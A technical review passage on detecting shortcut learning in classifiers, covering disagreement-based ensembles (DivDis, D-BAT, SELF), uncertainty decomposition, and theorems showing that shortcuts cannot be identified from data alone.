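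An ordinary ensemble would therefore probably reveal a shortcut that is about as easy to learn as the core feature, but miss the much easier ones, which do the most harm. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives the same reason for not relying on ordinary ensembles: every member has the same bias towards simple rules.

### Models trained to disagree

The method in that paper, DivDis, forces the models apart. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and usually two of them. Besides the labelled training set, it needs unlabelled examples from the conditions in which people will use the model. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities:

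- each head's cross-entropy loss on the labelled data;
- the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data;
- an optional penalty that keeps a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one head's prediction from the other's, and is zero when the two are statistically independent. Rewarding different predictions would not work as well, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would disagree everywhere while using the same feature. The mutual information penalty would rule out such a head, because its predictions would be completely predictable from the other head's and the mutual information would be high.

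DivDis then ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' outputs differ, has a person label the top few (16 in most experiments), and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. When the shortcut matched the label in every training example, DivDis did better with 4 such labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On Waterbirds, it improved worst-group accuracy by more than 15% over earlier methods when no method used background labels for tuning.

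The choice of unlabelled data matters because the penalty is lowest when the heads' predictions are independent. If 95% of the unlabelled birds also stood in front of the matching background, a bird classifier and a background classifier would usually agree, so the penalty would push the heads away from learning those two rules.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one after another, in a method called D-BAT. The first model gets ordinary training. The second minimizes its training loss plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data from outside the training distribution. In a task with labels 0 and 1, the penalty on one example is

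−ln(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the first model's probabilities for the two labels, and q₁ and q₀ are the second model's. The sum in brackets is the chance that the models would name different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

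Disagreement is informative because it can bound the first model's error on new data. Suppose at least one model fits both the training data and the new data. The first model's error on the new data then equals its disagreement with that model. This error can't exceed the first model's disagreement with whichever model fits the training data but differs from it most on the new data. Pagliardini and colleagues search for that most different model. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that the penalty encourages the models to use different features, and report that it reduced shortcut learning on several datasets.

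The bound works in only one direction. If no well-fitting model differs much from the first, the first model's error must be small, but a large disagreement doesn't show that the first model is wrong. More generally, when training forces two models to disagree, their disagreement shows that the training data allow a second rule, but it isn't evidence about any ordinary model. Large networks can often fit a training set while giving almost arbitrary predictions elsewhere, so the second rule may not correspond to a feature that a person would recognise.

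Disagreement-based methods are most useful when the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, which is where training loss is least informative. Pagliardini and colleagues note that earlier methods, including Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, fail in this extreme case. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, point out that DivDis and D-BAT were designed for it and do less well when the training set contains some examples that conflict with the shortcut.

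### Comparing a briefly trained model with the final one

LaBonte and colleagues use two versions of the same network, one saved early in training and one from the end. If the network learns the shortcut first and the core feature later, the two versions should differ most on conflicting examples. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), works as follows:

1. Run both versions on held-out examples, which need no labels at this stage.
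2. Score each example by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions. This is Σ fₖ ln(fₖ/gₖ), where fₖ and gₖ are the final and early versions' probabilities for class k.
3. Ask for the labels of the n examples with the highest scores.
4. Continue training the last layer of the final network on those examples, with the classes balanced.

For example, if the final version gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 for a waterbird on land and the early version gives it 0.1, the score is 0.75. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the score is 0.02.

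The table gives worst-group accuracy for several ways of choosing the examples. The CivilComments figures are not comparable with those for Just Train Twice, because LaBonte and colleagues merge all identities into one shortcut feature.

| How the examples were chosen | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss, final version | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
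| Highest loss, early version | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement between the versions | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Selecting examples by disagreement performed nearly as well as DFR while requiring labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples. But the value of disagreement as a signal should be judged against random selection, which did surprisingly well. Disagreement beat random selection by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on CelebA and 5.7 on MultiNLI, and was 1.4 points worse on CivilComments. The CelebA difference is well within the variation between runs. All these versions of SELF also used a small set of group labels to choose their settings.

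LaBonte and colleagues found more direct evidence in the examples selected by disagreement. Worst-group examples made up a larger share of these than of the held-out data. The researchers described this as the first evidence of its kind, but cautioned that the share of worst-group examples doesn't fully explain the accuracies.

CivilComments illustrates an advantage of disagreement over loss. Worst-group accuracy fell during training on that dataset, so the early version of the model was less biased than the later one, whereas Just Train Twice assumes the early version is more biased. Comparing two versions can work whichever one relies more on the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model, in which disagreement is higher on minority examples either way. They suggest that high loss picks out the hardest or noisiest examples, while disagreement picks out those the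 models are most uncertain about.

### Disagreement with the label

Some methods use the word "disagreement" for something else. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, train a deliberately biased model with the same generalized cross-entropy as Learning from Failure. They then train a second model on examples drawn with a probability proportional to

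1 − p

where p is the biased model's probability for the recorded label. Utama and colleagues used the same weight in one version of their method. Han and colleagues call it the disagreement probability, but it compares a model with a label, not with another model. If L is the biased model's cross-entropy loss, then p = e^(−L) and the weight is 1 − e^(−L), apart from a temperature setting that adjusts the model's confidence. The weight rises whenever the loss rises, so the method's results belong with the evidence about high loss.

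The weight also equals the size of an example's pull under cross-entropy, so the two kinds of image balance at the same point as before. With 99 aligned images for every conflicting one, each kind supplies half of the second model's training examples if the biased model gives the label a probability of 0.99 on aligned images and 0.01 on conflicting ones. If those probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, conflicting images would supply only 8%. The method therefore depends on how confident the biased model is.

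Han and colleagues report large accuracy gains on two datasets in which only 0.5% of the training images were conflicting. On face photographs, where the task is to tell young from old and the shortcut is gender, accuracy on conflicting test images rose from 55.93% to 76.80%. On Colored MNIST, balanced accuracy rose from 60.94% to 97.52%.

These gains also depended on starting the second model from the biased model's parameters. When Han and colleagues left out that step, accuracy on Colored MNIST was only 66.47%. A plot for Colored MNIST gives better evidence for the weights, since conflicting images generally had higher weights than aligned ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the biased model captures the shortcut. That model may also have learned a different shortcut from the model people want to correct, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* argues that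 such methods depend on how well the two match.

Comparing a model with labels rather than with another model also brings back the problem of wrong labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, warn that mislabelled majority examples can dominate an error set, even when the model is robust to label noise.

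Suppose that 10% of the training labels in every Waterbirds group were flipped, and that the wrong labels didn't change what classifiers learn. A classifier that used only the background would contradict the recorded label on 216 of the 240 images where bird and background conflict, and on about 455 mislabelled aligned images. Only about a third of its errors would therefore be on conflicting images. But it would still differ from a classifier that used only the bird on exactly the 240 conflicting images, so disagreement between models is worth keeping separate from disagreement with labels.

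### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

When an ensemble is uncertain about an image, its members may be making conflicting predictions or may all be unsure. The entropy of a prediction makes it possible to distinguish the two. For class probabilities pₖ, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With three classes, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.099. Dividing by the maximum gives a scale from 0 to 1.

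The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. It is the sum of two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within the models + mutual information

The average entropy of the models' individual predictions measures how uncertain those predictions are. Subtracting it from the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction leaves the mutual information, which measures disagreement because it equals the average KL divergence from each model's prediction to the ensemble's average.

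Take three models that each give a different class a probability of 1. Their average prediction gives each class one third, so the total entropy is 1.099. Each model is certain, so the average entropy within the models is 0, and the mutual information is 1.099, the highest possible value. Now take three models that each give every class a probability of one third. The average prediction and the total entropy are the same as before, but each model's own entropy is also 1.099, so the mutual information is 0. On the scale from 0 to 1, these and two other cases look like this:

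| Predictions of the three models | Total entropy | Average within models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each certain of a different class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All completely unsure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two certain of one class, one certain of another | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| All certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row holds even when all three models use the same shortcut and misclassify the image.

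Researchers disagree about whether mutual information is a good measure of what a model doesn't know. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, illustrate the dispute with a coin of unknown bias. One view is that someone knows least about the coin when every bias is equally likely. Mutual information is only about 0.28 bits in that case, compared with 1 bit when the coin is known to always land the same way up but nobody knows which.

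Wimmer and colleagues suggest that both views are valid, but for different learning situations, and that shortcuts produce the conflicting kind of uncertainty. They argue that at most one of several conflicting rules can be true, so the others must rest on spurious patterns.

### The experiment with coloured digits

To test this, they sorted the MNIST digits into three classes, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and left out the zeros. They added a shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training images. The shortcut was either the colour of the whole image (red, green or blue, depending on the class) or a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. They trained ensembles of three small networks for 25 epochs and repeated each experiment three times.

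They then showed the ensembles uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had never seen and that belongs to none of the classes. They also measured accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, where guessing would give 33%.

| Shortcut in training | Disagreement on the zeros | Accuracy on digits without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | widely spread, rarely complete | 97% |
| Colour, 50% of images | somewhat raised | 95% |
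| Colour, 95% | close to the maximum | 67% |
| Colour, 100% | close to the maximum | 41% |
| Pixel, 50% | as spread out as with no shortcut | 87% |
| Pixel, 95% | raised, but less than with colour | 67% |
| Pixel, 100% | raised, then lower late in training | 68% |

With a strong colour shortcut, the networks were almost fully confident but predicted different classes. Without a shortcut, both kinds of uncertainty varied widely from image to image. The plots cover only the least confident 20% of test predictions. Colour again produced strong disagreement in ensembles of five networks. Disagreement was generally lower when the test images were uncoloured digits from the three training classes instead of zeros, but it stayed high for the perfect colour shortcut.

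The result supports a link between shortcuts and disagreement, but probably not for the reason given at the start, that different models learn different features. In the 100% colour condition, accuracy without colour was only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that all three networks relied mainly on colour. The zeros had no colour, and each network seems to have classified them in its own arbitrary way. Had the zeros been red, all three would presumably have predicted the class for digits 1 to 3. If so, an ensemble can reveal a shared shortcut when the shortcut is missing from the input, but not when it is present and misleading.

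Wimmer and colleagues could compare ensembles trained with and without a shortcut, but someone with a single ensemble can't. People also commonly use high disagreement to detect inputs unlike the training data. The zeros were unlike the training data in every condition, yet the ensemble trained without a shortcut gave only weak signs of this. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on both how unfamiliar the input is and whether the ensemble learned a shortcut, and it can't show how much each contributes.

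Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous or contradictory data can also lead models to conflicting rules. They expect this to matter less, because such data should make each model less confident, which limits how high the mutual information can be. If the average entropy within the models is 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1, the mutual information can't exceed 0.4. With limited data, though, the two quantities are hard to separate.

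The second limit is that models may agree because they have all learned the same shortcut. Wimmer and colleagues' single-pixel experiment may contain an example. When the pixel was in every training image, the networks began to agree more in later epochs, which they call a sort of model collapse. Accuracy on images without the pixel did not fall at the same time, so it isn't clear that a shared shortcut caused the agreement.

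### When models share a shortcut

Murali and colleagues provide a clearer case, in which a planted shortcut made an ensemble more certain. They used KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, and added a white patch whose position indicated the class. They trained one ensemble of simple linear models on images with the patch and another on images without it. The average entropy was 1.04 without the patch and 0.107 with it, well below the 0.491 for ordinary MNIST digits. Using a method that shows which pixels affect a prediction, they confirmed that the models trained with the patch relied heavily on it.

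This entropy is the average of the individual models' entropies, not the mutual information, so it measures confidence rather than agreement. Confident models can still contradict each other, as they did on Wimmer and colleagues' zeros. Here they very probably agreed, because the patch identified the correct class in every image. A search for high uncertainty would therefore have missed the images with the shortcut.

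Contrary to the usual inference, Murali and colleagues argue that the examples to inspect are those that are suspiciously easy for a hard task. They prefer to measure this by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on its answer, partly because ensembles of small models can miss complicated shortcuts. They tested this on chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. An ensemble of small networks exposed simple artefacts in the images but not the drains. Even a small network trained specifically to detect drains reached an AUC of only 0.58. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A larger network had an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax when the patients had a drain and 0.74 when they didn't.

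The most detailed recent evidence on shared errors comes from robotics. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three models to predict what a robot's camera will show after the robot pushes a T-shaped block. Each model was trained on a different sample of the data, but all three took their input from the same frozen encoder, a pretrained image network whose parameters stay fixed. Khan and Šiljak measured whether the models disagreed more when their predictions got worse.

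In familiar conditions, disagreement one step ahead had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's predicted position. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, however, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal level while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's movement, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level, the largest rise from any change in conditions they tested.

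The cause was that none of the three predictors had learned to use the block's motion. During training, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the latest image and the robot's action almost determined the next image. On a slippery floor the block keeps sliding, and a predictor needs to compare several images to see how fast. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed all signs of motion, the predictors' errors on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The predictors didn't use this information even though it was available in the encoder's output, from which a separate classifier could partly recognise the slippery floor (AUC 0.77).

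This problem has the same structure as shortcut learning, although Khan and Šiljak don't describe it that way and the predictors are not classifiers. A rule that ignores motion was good enough in training but failed when conditions changed. Every predictor had learned that rule, so their agreement was no sign that it still worked. The study covers one task and three predictors. These had much less training than the published model, but that model ignored motion too.

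Khan and Šiljak doubt that varying the ensemble's starting parameters would help, because motion was redundant and the predictors could fit the data without learning about it. Pagliardini and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that build diverse models on a fixed encoder. If the encoder has discarded a feature, no model built on it can recover that feature. They therefore train their models without a shared encoder.

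Comparing the predictions with what actually happened worked better. On the slippery floor, the difference between the predicted and observed encoder output rose to 2.08 times its normal level. This measure is much closer to a loss than to disagreement, and like a loss, it can be computed only once the correct answer is known.

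## The case that no signal from the data alone can identify a shortcut

Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't determine which feature is the shortcut. Loss and disagreement both come from the training examples and the models trained on them, so the proof applies to both signals unless someone adds an assumption.

### One dataset, two explanations

Each example has a binary label and two binary features, and the two labels are equally common. The features can be thought of as the shape and colour of a digit, as in the two-colour version of Colored MNIST. Half the examples were collected under one set of conditions, or environment, and half under another. The dataset does not record which environment each example came from.

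Suppose first that shape is the core feature. The label matches the shape in 75% of examples in both environments. Colour depends on the label and matches it in 80% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall.

Now suppose colour is the core feature. The label matches the colour in 85% of examples in both environments. Shape follows the label, matching it in 80% of examples in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall.

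Either way, whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of each kind of example:

| Features that match the label | Calculation | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Only colour | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Only shape | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

Both processes produce these four shares, so no amount of data could show which process generated it. A model that relied on colour would be using a shortcut in the first case and the core feature in the second.

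### What the losses would be

Lin and colleagues don't calculate losses for this example, but they give the numbers needed to do so. The best possible predictor assigns each label its true probability given both features. When shape and colour point to the same label, that label is correct in 0.6375 / (0.6375 + 0.0375), or 94.4%, of cases. When they point to different labels, colour is right in 0.2125 / (0.2125 + 0.1125), or 65.4%, of cases. The predictor therefore always assigns the higher probability to the label that colour points to.

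| Features that match the label | Probability of the correct label | Loss | If shape is the core feature | If colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.944 | 0.06 | aligned | aligned |
| Only colour | 0.654 | 0.42 | aligned | conflicting |
| Only shape | 0.346 | 1.06 | conflicting | aligned |
| Neither | 0.056 | 2.89 | conflicting | conflicting |

The predictor misclassifies the last two rows, which make up 15% of the examples. If shape is the core feature, these are exactly the conflicting examples, so the error set identifies them with 100% precision and recall.

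If colour is the core feature, the same errors are noise, meaning examples where colour happens to point to the wrong label. Only a quarter of them conflict with the shortcut, the same share as among all examples, so selecting the errors would find conflicting examples no better than selecting at random. Yet each example has the same loss in both cases.

Disagreement has the same problem. A shape classifier and a colour classifier would differ on 32.5% of the examples under either process. That would show that the data support two rules, but not which one is the shortcut. Recording the loss at every epoch or examining gradients or internal features wouldn't help, because the same training procedure applied to statistically identical data gives statistically identical results.

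### The general theorem

Theorem 1 extends the example to essentially any dataset that mixes several environments. Another process, whose core features include at least part of the shortcut, could have produced the same inputs and labels.

The proof reverses the order in which the features are generated. It first draws the shortcut feature with its observed frequency, then the label with its observed probability given the shortcut, and finally the old core feature with its observed probability given the other two. Multiplying these probabilities gives the original joint distribution. But Lin and colleagues define core features (which they call invariant) as the direct causes of the label, and the label now depends directly on the old shortcut, so the old shortcut counts as a core feature.

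The theorem guarantees that such a process exists, but the process may be implausible. Somebody could write down a process in which the background of a photograph determines the species of the bird, but nobody would believe it. People can still recognise such a shortcut, but they have to use knowledge about birds and photographs that isn't in the dataset.

### The experiment with colour as the core feature

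Lin and colleagues checked the argument on two image datasets. The core feature is shape in CMNIST, the usual two-colour version of Colored MNIST, and colour in MCOLOR, which they built for the purpose. The training data follow the two processes above. In the test data, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time, while the core feature is as reliable as in training.

Three of the methods they compared used no environment labels: plain training, Learning from Failure, and Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021). Learning from Failure gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a biased network. EIIL, like EVaLS, uses the outputs of an ordinary trained classifier, called the reference model, to divide examples into two contrasting environments. It then trains a new model to use features whose relation to the label is the same in both.

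The fourth method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for stable features in the same way but receives the true environments. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Knows the environments | CMNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

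Learning from Failure relied mainly on colour in both datasets and EIIL on shape, so each was right in only one of them. For the three methods without environment labels, training accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the datasets, as expected if the training data are statistically the same. IRM's training accuracy was 71.4% on one dataset and 84.9% on the other, because its environment labels distinguished the two.

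EIIL chose shape both times because of how it splits the data. Suppose the reference model uses only colour, and EIIL separates the model's correct predictions from its errors. Colour then matches the label for 100% of examples in one environment and 0% in the other, while shape matches it for 75% in both. Shape therefore looks stable and colour looks unstable, whichever is the core feature. In the true environments, however, the shortcut is always the feature whose match rate changes.

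Creager and colleagues had already found this dependence on the reference model. They varied the share of wrong labels in CMNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label, and kept colour matching the label 85% of the time on average. With more than 20% label noise, EIIL did at least as well as IRM given the dataset's own environments. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so plain training learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. When they gave EIIL a reference model hand-coded to use only colour, it did well at every noise level. EIIL therefore works if its reference model relies on the shortcut, but it can't establish that the model does.

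### The reply that shortcuts are easier

Lin and colleagues accept that the theorem treats all features alike, whereas real networks and tasks do not. They think existing methods succeed because the algorithm, the model or the data supplies the missing assumption, and they ask researchers to state it openly. The most common assumption, behind Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, is that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

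There is good evidence that networks prefer simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones. The networks relied only on the simple feature, and randomising all the complex ones left their outputs unchanged, even though the networks could have learned those features perfectly.

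LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small network trained with stochastic gradient descent. The label depends on whether two of the inputs are equal, while a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't, even with enough data that the network could learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent.

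The full proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the core feature. They also point out that methods such as Just Train Twice rely on assumptions about the order of learning that still lack theoretical justification.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give an explicit condition for when the reply holds:

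βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

Here βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and α is the share of aligned examples. With two labels, the model misclassifies an example when its loss is above ln 2, or about 0.693. If the condition holds, there is a period early in training when every conflicting example has a loss above this threshold and every aligned example has a loss below it, so the error set would contain exactly the conflicting examples.

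When 95% of examples are aligned, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% it needs to be twice as strong, and at 55% ten times as strong. This fits the finding that Learning from Failure did harm on Colored MNIST when conflicting images were common.

The result applies to a simplified model of network training, and to losses calculated from the network's average output over random starting parameters. Users also can't use it to determine whether a new dataset qualifies, because Fazla and Hashemi leave the two strengths undefined and treat them as unknown.

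*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies what happens when the shortcut isn't much easier to learn than the core feature. Its inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and both features can be made as complex as desired. In one set of experiments, each feature is the product of several entries, for instance 4 for the shortcut and 10 for the core feature. The network learns the shortcut well before the core feature, and Just Train Twice finds the examples where the two conflict.

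In another set, the features have a staircase structure that a network learns piece by piece, so it learns parts of both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the flagged examples matched the truly conflicting ones by dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. This score never reached 0.5, and giving the flagged examples extra weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. A more difficult image dataset gave a similar result.

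Researchers have concluded that the standard benchmarks are biased towards shortcuts much simpler than the core feature, which makes methods based on early errors look better than they are. They also found that a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature still slowed learning of the core feature. A shortcut can therefore interfere with learning without producing a clean set of early errors.

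Even a perfect measure of how easy each feature is to learn would not identify the shortcut. A network that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones ought to learn colour first. In MCOLOR, a similar task, the plain network's preference for colour helped it. Assuming that the easier feature is the shortcut is reasonable for recognising birds, because people know that the background is easy to learn and irrelevant, but they know this from understanding the task rather than from the data alone.

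### Information that restores identification

The two processes in Lin and colleagues' example differ in which feature's match rate changes between environments, so environment labels are one way to identify the core feature. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring feature importance in a trained model. Core and shortcut features may look equally important in one environment, but comparing several shows that reliance on the shortcut is unstable.

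People often don't have ready-made environments, so Lin and colleagues use other information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. Their method, ZIN, learns how to divide the data using this information and trains a model whose features remain stable across the division. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, it can identify the core features if and only if two conditions hold:

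- Once the core features are known, no division based on the extra information says anything more about the label.
- For every shortcut feature, at least one such division changes how the feature relates to the label.

Environments constructed freely from the labels, or from the inputs and labels together, violate the first condition. Lin and colleagues say EIIL's division does this. Dividing the data by training loss also uses the inputs and labels, so it needs its own assumption, such as that the model relies on the shortcut.

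The extra information does not have to label the shortcut itself. In one test on CelebA, the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and the shortcut was gender. ZIN had no gender annotations but could use others, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one of these annotations, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with plain training. It was 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender annotations, reached 75.0%.

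The information has to be of the right kind, however. Location worked better than climate measurements for classifying land cover from satellite data (66.1% against 62.5% on a continent absent from training). Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Choosing suitable information therefore requires some understanding of how the data arose.

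Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how different the environments need to be. They measure diversity by how much the average of the shortcut features, given the core features, varies between environments. In a model where the shortcut depends on the label, no amount of data identifies the core features if that dependence is the same in every environment. For example, if 95% of birds stood in front of the matching background in every photo collection, adding more collections wouldn't help identify the core features.

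When the environments differ in every shortcut feature, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the diversity. In artificial data, raising the diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. The results on Colored MNIST are less convincing. More diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM, but also from 54% to 76% for plain training, so much of the gain probably came from an easier dataset.

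Zhou and colleagues also show that even when the data contain enough information to identify the core feature, there may be no efficient way to find it. They construct worst cases in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a manageable number of examples, but any efficient algorithm that did so would also solve another problem they assume to be hard. Recovery is easier when there are few core features, or when the shortcut's correlation with the label visibly varies, as they think it roughly does in Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST.

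*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) finds the same impossibility for graph data. In place of environment labels, it suggests assuming that the feature more closely related to the label in one environment is also more closely related to it in the others. In Lin and colleagues' second process, shape matches the label less often than colour in both environments, so this assumption rules the process out only if one also knows whether the core feature is the one more closely related to the label.

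The simplest solution is often to collect labels from the conditions in which people will use the model. When shape and colour imply different labels, shape is right for about 96% of images in the CMNIST test data, and colour is right for about 98% in MCOLOR. One such labelled image would nearly always be enough to choose correctly between shape and colour, which helps explain why *Diversify and Disambiguate* needed so few labels.

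### Correlation, use and failure

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate: a shortcut's correlation with the label in training, a model's use of the shortcut, and the model's failure on new data. Li analyzes a linear classifier with one core feature and one shortcut feature, trained with a penalty on large weights.

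If the core feature always matches the label, any positive correlation between the shortcut and the label puts some weight on the shortcut, but the core feature keeps the larger weight. Examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label would still have a higher loss than aligned ones, because the shortcut's weight counts against the correct label. This loss gap would be evidence that the classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut, but that reliance would not cause a wrong prediction under any conditions.

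If the core feature is noisy, the classifier follows the shortcut entirely once the shortcut matches the training labels more often than the core feature does. Whether this causes harm depends on the new data. In one of Li's simulations, the core feature matched the label 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut matched it 90% of the time. Following the shortcut would give an error rate of 65% on new data where it matched 35% of the time, but 15% where it matched 85% of the time, which is better than the 22.5% from following the core feature.

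The training data and training losses are the same whether relying on the shortcut will turn out to be harmful or useful, so no one can tell from them which it will be.

### Whether a shortcut is a fact about the data

Under most definitions, whether something is a shortcut depends partly on the purpose of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), for example, starts its definition from the features relevant to solving a task in the intended way.

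In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define spurious correlations in a way that people can test on the data alone. They argue that in tasks meant to require an understanding of language, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. They tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three labels, to see whether each word appeared with one label more than a third of the time. A very large number did, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to".

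Lin and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the definition supplies the missing assumption when it counts all such correlations as spurious in advance. But whether to adopt the definition depends on what the model is for. Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. A person can reasonably use the word just to sort reviews into positive and negative ones, but has to control for it when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, since a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negative review.

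*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how researchers use the term "spurious correlation" and finds that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed to generalize, wouldn't be used by a human, or were socially or ethically harmful. These objections don't always apply together. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia-diagnosis network that had learned to detect a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Such a network might remain accurate as long as the same hospitals used it, although no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from the token.

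## How much of a high-loss set is hard, mislabelled or rare instead

Even when people agree on what the shortcut is and a network relies on it, most of the network's high-loss examples may not conflict with the shortcut, because conflicting examples are usually few and aligned examples can have a high loss for other reasons. For several benchmarks, the published figures are detailed enough to work out what the flagged examples were.

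### Precision when conflicting examples are few

Let c be the share of training examples that conflict with the shortcut, r the share of those that a method flags (its recall), and f the share of aligned examples that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = c·r / (c·r + (1 − c)·f)

Take a flag that catches 90% of the conflicting examples and only 5% of the aligned ones. In a training set of 10,000 examples, it would do as follows:

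| Conflicting share | Conflicting examples flagged | Aligned examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

The flag is equally good in every row. When 5% of examples conflict with the shortcut, as in Waterbirds, half of the examples it flags are aligned with the shortcut, and when only 0.5% conflict, a common setting for Colored MNIST, more than 90% are aligned.

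When 1% of examples conflict with the shortcut, a flagging method must be 99 times as likely to flag a conflicting example as an aligned one to reach 50% precision. Even if it flags every conflicting example, it can flag only about 1% of the aligned ones. If difficulty, wrong labels and class rarity together cause one in a hundred aligned examples to be flagged, those examples will make up about half the flagged set or more.

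### An enrichment theorem and its assumptions

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a more optimistic calculation. Their method trains a network briefly, then sends the examples it classifies correctly to an "easy" branch of a tree and its errors to a "hard" branch, and repeats the split. They prove that the first set of errors contains more than its share of conflicting examples. If ρ is the share of aligned examples and the network's prediction matches the shortcut with probability 1 − ε, the conflicting share of the errors is

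(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

This is Bayes' rule with r = 1 − ε and f = ε. The paper's values for Waterbirds, ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, give a 72% share of conflicting examples, about 14 times their share of the training set.

The theorem explicitly assumes that the network follows the shortcut almost everywhere. The proof also requires ε to be the same for aligned and conflicting examples, and the recorded labels to be correct. It therefore leaves out most of the ordinary causes of high loss, or combines them into the single small number ε.

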